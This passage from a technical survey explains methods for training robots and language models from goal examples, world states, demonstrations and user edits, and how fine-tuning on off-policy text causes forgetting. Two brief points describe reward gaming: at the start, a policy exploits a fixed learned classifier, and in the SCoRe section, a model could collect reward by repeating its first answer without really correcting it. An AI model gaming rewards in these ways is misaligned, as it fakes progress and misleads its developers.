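| Cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled at most 0.4 per cent of the states the robot visited. The fixed classifier failed on all three tasks, which is strong evidence that exploitation is a practical problem. The results for VICE alone and questions alone are harder to interpret, because in simulation both methods varied considerably between training runs.

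A classifier trained on many examples of the desired end state can represent a condition that several different states satisfy. In one task, the shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one. A single goal image would have required it to use the same slot every time.

### Predicting success without a reward

VICE learns a reward and then a policy that maximises it. Eysenbach and colleagues skip learning a reward and train a classifier to predict whether an action will lead to success later. They call the method recursive classification of examples because the prediction for one step depends on the prediction for the next.

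Let $C(s,a)$ be the classifier's output and $q(s,a) = C/(1-C)$ the corresponding odds. The method weights its training data so that $q$ estimates the discounted probability of future success. The ideal classifier then satisfies

$$q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take there. The algorithm does not know $p(\text{success}\mid s)$, so it uses the examples in its place:

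1. For a goal example, it samples an action from the current policy and trains the classifier towards 1, with weight $1-\gamma$.
2. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, it samples $a'$ from the current policy and calculates $w = q(s',a')$. It then trains the classifier towards $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$, with weight $1+\gamma w$.
3. It changes the policy to favour actions with a higher $C$, collects new experience and repeats the process.

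Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the classifier gives $\tfrac13$ for the next step, so $w = 0.5$. The target for the current step is then $0.45/1.45 \approx 0.31$. This is equivalent to odds of 0.45, which is 0.9 times the odds at the next step. In this way, predictions of success spread backwards from the examples to the actions that lead to them.

The recorded steps can come from an old version of the robot's policy or from a different policy, because a step only has to record where an action led, which does not depend on who chose the action. The prediction is still about what the robot would do now, because $a'$ comes from the current policy.

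How often each state appears in the records still matters. Examples alone cannot show how likely a state is to count as a success, because by Bayes' rule

$$p(\text{success}\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s\mid \text{success})\;p_U(\text{success})}{p_U(s)},$$

where $p_U(s)$ is how often the person visits the state. The algorithm assumes that she visits states as often as they appear in the robot's records. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier methods made the same assumption without stating it.

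The assumption fails when the person's abilities differ from the robot's. In their example, a person tidying up usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Suppose 80 per cent of the examples show the high shelf and 20 per cent the low one, only because of this habit. If the robot's records contain the low shelf four times as often as the high one, the method rates the high shelf as 16 times more likely to count as success. The robot would then attempt the harder task unnecessarily.

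Eysenbach and colleagues also analysed a cautious version designed for the worst possible $p_U$. It brings the distribution of states the agent visits as close as possible to that of the examples, so the agent tries to reach many kinds of success, not only the easiest. This protects against mislabelled examples, but it doesn't remove the pull towards the high shelf. The main experiments used the ordinary version with fresh practice, which also did well by the cautious standard in preliminary tests.

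With 200 success examples per task, recursive classification outperformed VICE, SQIL and several other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer a nail, two tasks on which none of the other methods made progress. All the methods struggled with harder tasks that used camera images. Recursive classification also failed when the researchers gave it full demonstrations, presumably because it treated every state on the way to the goal as a success.

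### States that people leave behind

People produce goal examples to tell an agent what they want, but they also leave evidence of their preferences, without meaning to, in the places where they have lived and worked. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its owner, Alice, forgot to tell it not to break the vase. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

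The robot sees only the final state $s$, so it has to consider every past that could have led there:

$$P(s\mid r) = \sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s} P(\tau\mid r).$$

Suppose the robot initially thinks Alice is as likely to care about the vase as not. If she cares, she never breaks it. If she doesn't, each trip across the room has a 50 per cent chance of breaking it. An intact vase after one trip raises the probability that she cares to 67 per cent, and after five trips to 97 per cent.

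Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the one the designer had specified and tested the combined reward in small grid worlds. In one, the robot avoided the vase. In another, it saw that Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, so it put in the next battery. Robots that were penalized for side effects did not replace the battery when their instructions left out the train, because they treated using the battery as harm.

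The inference has several premises. The robot has to know how the environment works, and designers have to supply the relevant features. Alice must already have been acting there, for a length of time that the robot knows at least roughly, and she must usually choose better options over worse ones, as in the Boltzmann model. Each premise can fail:

- **Alice had no opportunity to cause the damage.** In one test the vase was far from any sensible route of hers, so its survival revealed nothing, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where she had started, it considered routes that passed the vase and avoided it.
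- **The robot misjudges how long she has been there.** If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still protects the vase but may underestimate what she wants done. Someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps seems not to care much about apples.
- **The robot misunderstands the environment.** If it does not know that leaves fall by themselves, it may conclude that she put them on the lawn.
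- **Nobody produced the desirable state.** People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so the method would not infer this preference.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with too many possible pasts to list. The algorithm learns a compact description of states from other experience in the environment, and a model that runs backwards in time. It simulates backwards from the observed state to a possible starting point, then forwards from there under the current reward. If a vase is intact in the backward run but broken in the forward run, the algorithm raises the reward for intact vases.

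In some cases, the algorithm could reproduce a skill of a simulated running robot, such as balancing on its front leg, from a single state. That state included the speed of every joint, which a photograph would not show. It also came from a policy trained for the skill, whereas people often leave things in a state they do not want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his messy room. A robot could not easily tell from the mess how clean he would like the room to be.

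## Fine-tuning language models on text they did not write

Training a language model on written demonstrations or edited drafts means training it on text that it did not write, or wrote only in part. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that this makes a model lose abilities it already had. Others reply that developers can avoid most of the damage by training more gently or by rewriting the text first.

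### Context, action and weight

Li and colleagues express the main training methods in one formula. Each update tries to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a(\cdot\mid s)}\big[w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

sometimes with a penalty for changing the model too much. Here $p_s$ supplies the context, which is the text so far, and $p_a$ supplies the next action. The weight $w$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that action.

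| Method | Who writes the context? | Who chooses the next action? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrator | Demonstrator | 1 |
| Policy gradient | Model | Model | Advantage |
| On-policy distillation | Model | Model | $\log\big(\pi_E(a\mid s)/\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)$ |

The advantage is a response's reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so every token in a right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25.

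On-policy distillation weights each token the student writes by the log of the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. If the student gave a token probability 0.4, its weight is $\log(0.01/0.4)$, or −3.7, when the teacher would have given it 0.01, and 0.7 when the teacher would have given it 0.8. The DAgger-style training described earlier uses contexts from both models but takes every action from the teacher, with a weight of 1.

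A supervised loss can also be on-policy. If developers give right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and weight each answer's gradient by the reward itself, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. The policy gradient then becomes supervised fine-tuning on the model's own right answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to shorten a model's reasoning by keeping only answers that were both right and below a length limit. On five maths benchmarks, the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0 to 59.9 per cent.

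### On-policy distillation step by step

Agarwal and others described on-policy distillation in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). In its basic form, training repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a complete response.
2. The teacher reads the response. At each position, it calculates how probable it finds each possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
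3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

A common loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence defined earlier, summed over the response. The teacher can score a finished response in one pass, which is much faster than generating one token by token. A 500-token response provides 500 signals, while reinforcement learning usually provides one score for the whole text. But developers need the teacher's token probabilities, which Li and colleagues note are unavailable for closed models such as GPT and Gemini. A weak student's early text can also be too poor for the scores to help, as in the software experiments described earlier.

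In one experiment in the 2023 paper, the teacher and student were the same size. The teacher, already fine-tuned on grade-school maths problems, solved 20.5 per cent of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4 per cent. After distillation, students outperformed the teacher, and those that trained on their own text did best.

Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, cites a compute comparison by the developers of the Qwen models. From the same starting model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent on the AIME 2024 maths competition after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent after 1,800. The GPU hours do not include training the teacher.

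### The evidence that off-policy text causes forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on benchmarks of older abilities. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on those benchmarks, most sharply after training on maths.

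The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence between the original and trained models' answers to prompts from the new task. To study this with less computation, the researchers trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even digit as a right answer for a picture of an even digit. A curve based on the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

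The researchers then chose the correct labels for the digit task that were closest to the original network's answers. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on data from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between performance on the new task and forgetting. These results suggest that training on text from another source does little harm if the text is close to what the model would have written.

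Other researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also trains on wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version that gave wrong answers no weight, and it still stayed close to the original model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested it on the other tasks, harder maths and safety. Reinforcement learning matched or exceeded most of the gains from supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. Removing its penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main reason for the reduced forgetting.

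They also studied a simple simulation that used one bell curve to represent old knowledge and another to represent the new task. When the model was a single curve, learning the new task reduced its overlap with the old knowledge by 0.64 under supervised training and by 0.70 under reinforcement learning. When the model had two curves, supervised training reduced the overlap by 0.12, and reinforcement learning left the old curve almost unchanged. The advantage of reinforcement learning in this simulation therefore depended on whether the model could change one part of its behaviour without changing the rest.

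### How far the model has to move

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A with probability 0.60, correctly in style B with probability 0.01, and wrongly with probability 0.39. If it learns to answer only in style B, its distance from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 4.6$$

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If it drops the wrong answers and keeps both right styles in their original proportions, style A has a probability of 0.984 and style B 0.016. The distance is then $-\log 0.61$, or 0.49.

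No policy that always answers correctly can be closer to the original. If $p_C$ is the original model restricted to right answers, which together had probability $Z$, then every such policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log Z + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_C).$$

The first term is 0.49 nats for any perfect policy. The second comes from favouring one right answer over another, and is 4.1 nats for a model that always uses style B. If training made the model always use style A instead, the two terms would total only 0.51 nats.

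Reinforcement learning tends to change a model little more than the task requires, because it learns from the model's own samples. If about 60 of 100 sampled answers are correct in style A and one is correct in style B, most of the reinforcement goes to style A, which the model already favors. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the demonstrator, who may use style B every time.

The law in *RL's Razor* uses the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})$, which is infinite if the new model never gives an answer that the original sometimes gave. But if each trained model still answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is 1.1 nats for the model that keeps the original proportions of styles A and B, and 3.8 nats for the model that uses style B 98 per cent of the time and style A 1 per cent. The two models therefore rank in the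 same order in both directions.

However, the distance to the target does not determine where training ends up. Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on right answers it had written before training, a target only 0.49 nats away in the example. The models still forgot more than with reinforcement learning. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. Thinking Machines Lab reported that fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered answers, where the target distance is zero, made it worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate. A fixed sample contains only some of the answers a model might give, and repeated updates can pull the model towards those wordings.

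### Turning demonstrations into on-policy training

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and others, introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which uses the demonstrations to create a teacher. The teacher is a copy of the model that has the demonstration $y^*$ in its prompt. The student answers without seeing the demonstration, and the teacher scores the student's text token by token:

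$$\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t) = \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid y^*, s_t).$$

The teacher's parameters $\bar\theta$ are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher slowly improves too. If the demonstration is in style B, a teacher with that demonstration in its prompt may still assign high probability to the right answer written in style A, the model's usual style. The student can then learn the answer without adopting style B. This depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt.

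In the paper's main sequence, one model learned three skills in turn and kept both the earlier skills and its general abilities. In the theoretical analysis in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning differ little when a model learns a single task. *iSDFT* (2026) criticises SDFT for treating the teacher's distribution as the complete solution at each position, which favours learning over retention, and proposes moving only part of the way toward that distribution.

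In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model normally and save ten versions along the way. They then return to the starting model and train it mainly on answers from those versions, with a quarter of the targets taken from the original demonstrations. This avoids the need for a teacher that scores every token. The answers are closer to the current model's own output than a fixed set of expert text is, although the current model did not write them. The method retained more than ordinary fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning retained the most.

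Another option is to fine-tune on the new task as usual and use the model's own text only to preserve performance on old ones. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the latest model answer prompts from earlier tasks, then mix the highest-scoring answers into the data for the next task. If the old prompts are limited to 1 per cent of the number of new examples, 5,000 new examples allow only 50 old prompts, shared among all earlier tasks.

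They tested the method on a sequence of eight tasks, including classification, arithmetic, code and meeting summaries. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 1 per cent budget. The change on earlier tasks is the difference between each task's score just after the model learned it and its score at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Final average score | Change on earlier tasks | Meeting summaries |
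|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.0 | −13.9 | 59.2 |
| Replay of the original answers | 62.6 | −4.3 | 59.7 |
| SDFT | 61.2 | −1.0 | 27.8 |
| On-Policy Replay | 65.5 | −2.3 | 63.8 |

SDFT forgot the least, but partly failed to learn the summaries. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to the teacher anchoring the student too strongly when a task requires a large change. However, they describe SDFT as adding a penalty to the usual supervised loss, while in other descriptions the comparison with the teacher is the entire loss. Their result may therefore not apply to the original method.

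The quality of the replayed answers mattered as well as their source. With a 10 per cent budget, scores on earlier tasks fell by 0.65 points with the model's best answers, 1.37 with the original human or reference answers, and 3.47 with the model's worst answers. On-policy text therefore preserved old abilities better only when the answers were good. At that budget, replaying the original answers still gave a slightly higher final score, 66.1 compared with 65.9.

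### How much tuning explains

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting in these comparisons comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the batch size, the number of examples per update, rather than from off-policy text. Developers usually choose both by performance on the new task, so they may pick settings that greatly weaken older abilities for a tiny gain on the new task.

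In a tool-use experiment from the SDFT paper, lower settings reduced the new-task score by 1.03 percentage points, or one answer on the 97-example test, but preserved 9.27 points on older abilities. In the case where *Retaining by Doing* had found the worst forgetting from supervised fine-tuning, a different choice of settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. This contradicts that paper's conclusion that a small learning rate cannot reach the same performance.

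Joshi and colleagues then chose settings for both methods by adding the new-task gain to the change in older abilities. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percentage points:

| New task | Method | Gain on the new task | Loss on older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised fine-tuning | 28.5 | 2.7 |
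| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | Supervised fine-tuning | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were close on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, where it gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 when a loss of at most 3 points was allowed. SDFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates, though careless settings caused forgetting with it too. Tuning therefore explains much of the reported gap, but not all of it.

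The findings are compatible with the idea that divergence from the original model causes forgetting, because a gentler update may leave the model closer to where it started. Joshi and colleagues measured how far the parameters moved, which did not separate the harmful settings from the safe ones, but they did not report the divergence between the models' answers. *RL's Razor* also compared many settings and still found a gap, so a single bad learning rate cannot explain its results. A direct test would check whether the divergence law still predicts forgetting in the well-tuned models.

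Stopping training early does not fully prevent the loss of other abilities either. In one run by Khan and colleagues, a small model's score on competition maths rose from 48.1 to 52.5 per cent in the first 500 steps, while its score on a science test fell from 66.9 to 59.1. Another 4,500 steps raised the maths score to 62.4 and lowered the science score to 45.2.

### Rewriting expert answers

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, accept that distance from the original model matters. They challenge the premise that a developer who starts from expert text has to train on text far from the model, or else switch to an on-policy algorithm. Their method, projection sampling, rewrites each expert solution before training so that it becomes more probable under the model but keeps its content:

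1. The model reads the expert solution and begins an answer in its own words.
2. The program cuts the answer at a random point, and the model writes a new ending with the expert solution still in view.
3. The program accepts or rejects the new ending. It repeats these steps ten times for each block of text, then extends the answer by another block.

If $x$ is the old version and $x'$ the new one, the probability of acceptance is

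$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi_0(x')}{\pi_0(x)}\cdot\frac{\kappa(x\mid x')}{\kappa(x'\mid x)}\right\}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model without the expert solution, and $\kappa$ is the probability that the model proposes a given version when it can see the solution. Suppose the new ending is 20 times as probable as the old one without the solution, and 10 times as probable with it. The ratio is 2, so the program accepts the new ending. If the new ending were only 5 times as probable without the solution, the ratio would be 1/2 and the program would accept it half the time. The second fraction keeps the sample from favouring endings just because seeing the solution makes the model more likely to write them.

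With enough steps, the answers follow $p_C$, the closest distribution that preserves the content. In the earlier example, 98.4 per cent of the answers would then use style A, even though the original demonstrations used style B. In practice, the program runs for only a limited number of steps and relies on the prompt to keep the answers correct.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent. The older score is the average of five benchmarks in general knowledge, science and maths.

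| Training | Chemistry | Older score after chemistry | Medicine | Older score after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Original expert answers | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| One simple rewrite | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
| Projection sampling | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

The untrained model's older score here is the average of its five published results, which differs slightly from the 59.7 printed in the paper. Projection sampling was clearly better in chemistry. In medicine, a simple rewrite did nearly as well, and both left a substantial loss. Answers rewritten for one model worked badly for another, which supports the claim that closeness to the particular model matters.

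The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning may exaggerate the benefit. Joshi and colleagues used the same chemistry dataset with a model of the same family and size, and ordinary fine-tuning gained more while losing only 1.4 points on their set of older tasks. The demonstrations and tests differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but gentler training might have closed part of the gap. The rewriting also takes a lot of computation. By the paper's formula, one answer of the maximum length requires generating well over 100,000 tokens, although developers do the rewriting only once.

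### What a model cannot learn from its own text

Staying close to the original model is a poor goal if the model needs to learn something it would almost never produce. Suppose it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning samples eight answers, there is a 99.92 per cent chance that all eight are wrong. They then get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training on a single demonstration can raise the probability of the right answer immediately.

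Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the term "effective support expansion" for the way outside text makes useful behaviour reachable. On-policy training is better suited to improving behaviour that the model can already reach, and developers can use the two in sequence. In the experiments by Karan and colleagues, a small model solved 49.5 per cent of difficult maths problems after training on rewritten solutions. Reinforcement learning from that point raised the score to 54.5 per cent, compared with 45.7 per cent for reinforcement learning alone.

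Rewritten solutions can also expand what a model can do, because the expert still supplies the information. Another model had failed some chemistry problems in every one of many attempts. After training on rewritten solutions, it solved some of those problems in up to 67.2 per cent of attempts.

A model may give a demonstration low probability because the demonstrator has information that the model lacks, made a mistake, or chose one of several equally good wordings. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that some methods for reducing forgetting treat these cases alike. These methods multiply each token's loss by the probability that the model gives that token. A token with probability 0.001 then gets 1/900 the weight of a token with probability 0.9, even if it contains the fact that the developer wants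 to teach.

Their alternative also uses a stronger teacher model. If $p$ is the student model's probability for the demonstrated token, the training target gives that token a share of $p$. The remaining $1-p$ goes to a mixture of the student's and the teacher's predictions. When the student gives the demonstrated token a low probability, the teacher's predictions can therefore raise the target probability of that token or of another. This helps only when the teacher has more knowledge than the student. When the student lacks a fact, developers also have to weigh the risk, described earlier, that training on that fact encourages hallucination.

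### Recorded corrections and new mistakes

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that supervised fine-tuning on records of wrong answers followed by better ones often failed to teach a language model to correct itself. The records contained the mistakes of the model that had produced the data. Training changed the model's first answers, so it made different mistakes that the recorded corrections did not fit. This is covariate shift again, with the model's own first answer as part of the context. Training could also teach the model to make only trivial changes to its first answer.

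The researchers' method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), lets the model write both attempts during training. It has two stages:

1. The model receives a reward for a correct second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore has to improve its answers by correcting them and cannot simply get better at the first attempt.
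2. The model then trains on both attempts. The second earns a bonus if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a penalty if it does the reverse.

Without these measures, a model could get nearly as much reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it. On a set of competition maths problems, the original model's second attempts were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first. After SCoRe, they were 4.4 points more accurate than the first, and the first attempts had improved too. Supervised training on pairs of wrong and right answers made second attempts only 1.8 points more accurate than first attempts.

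This kind of training needs a way to check answers automatically. When people write the corrections, developers can rarely ask them to correct new mistakes after every update, but can continue to collect edits while people use the model.

### Learning from users' edits

People who ask a model to draft an email often edit the draft before sending it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework for learning from these edits. In each round, the model receives a context and writes a draft, which the user edits. The penalty is the edit distance between the two versions, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

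The CIPHER algorithm leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It prompts a language model to describe the preference behind a user's edit, such as short sentences, then stores the description with the context and retrieves it when a similar request arrives. In tests with summaries and emails, CIPHER's output needed the least editing among the methods compared, but GPT-4 simulated the user. Real users are less consistent and may edit for reasons that can't be inferred from the text.

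Developers can also use the edits to train the model itself. Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-Tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse three ways to interpret the same edit. Take the earlier case of a 200-token text, now an email, in which the user replaces five tokens:

- **Demonstration:** Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole edited email, even if the user only fixed the worst part.
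- **Preference:** The model learns only that the edited email is better than the draft.
- **Cost:** The draft receives a cost of 5, and training tries to produce drafts that need fewer changes. This judges text the model wrote, so the data are on-policy as long as the model has not changed much since.

Edit distance can be a poor measure of how much an edit matters. Changing "approved" to "rejected" may have a distance of 1, while a harmless change of greeting has a distance of 5. A distance of 0 is also ambiguous, because the user may have liked the draft or may not have read it carefully.

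Misra and colleagues derive separate guarantees for the three interpretations and show that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the model. On the two PRELUDE tasks, a method combining all three did better than any one alone.
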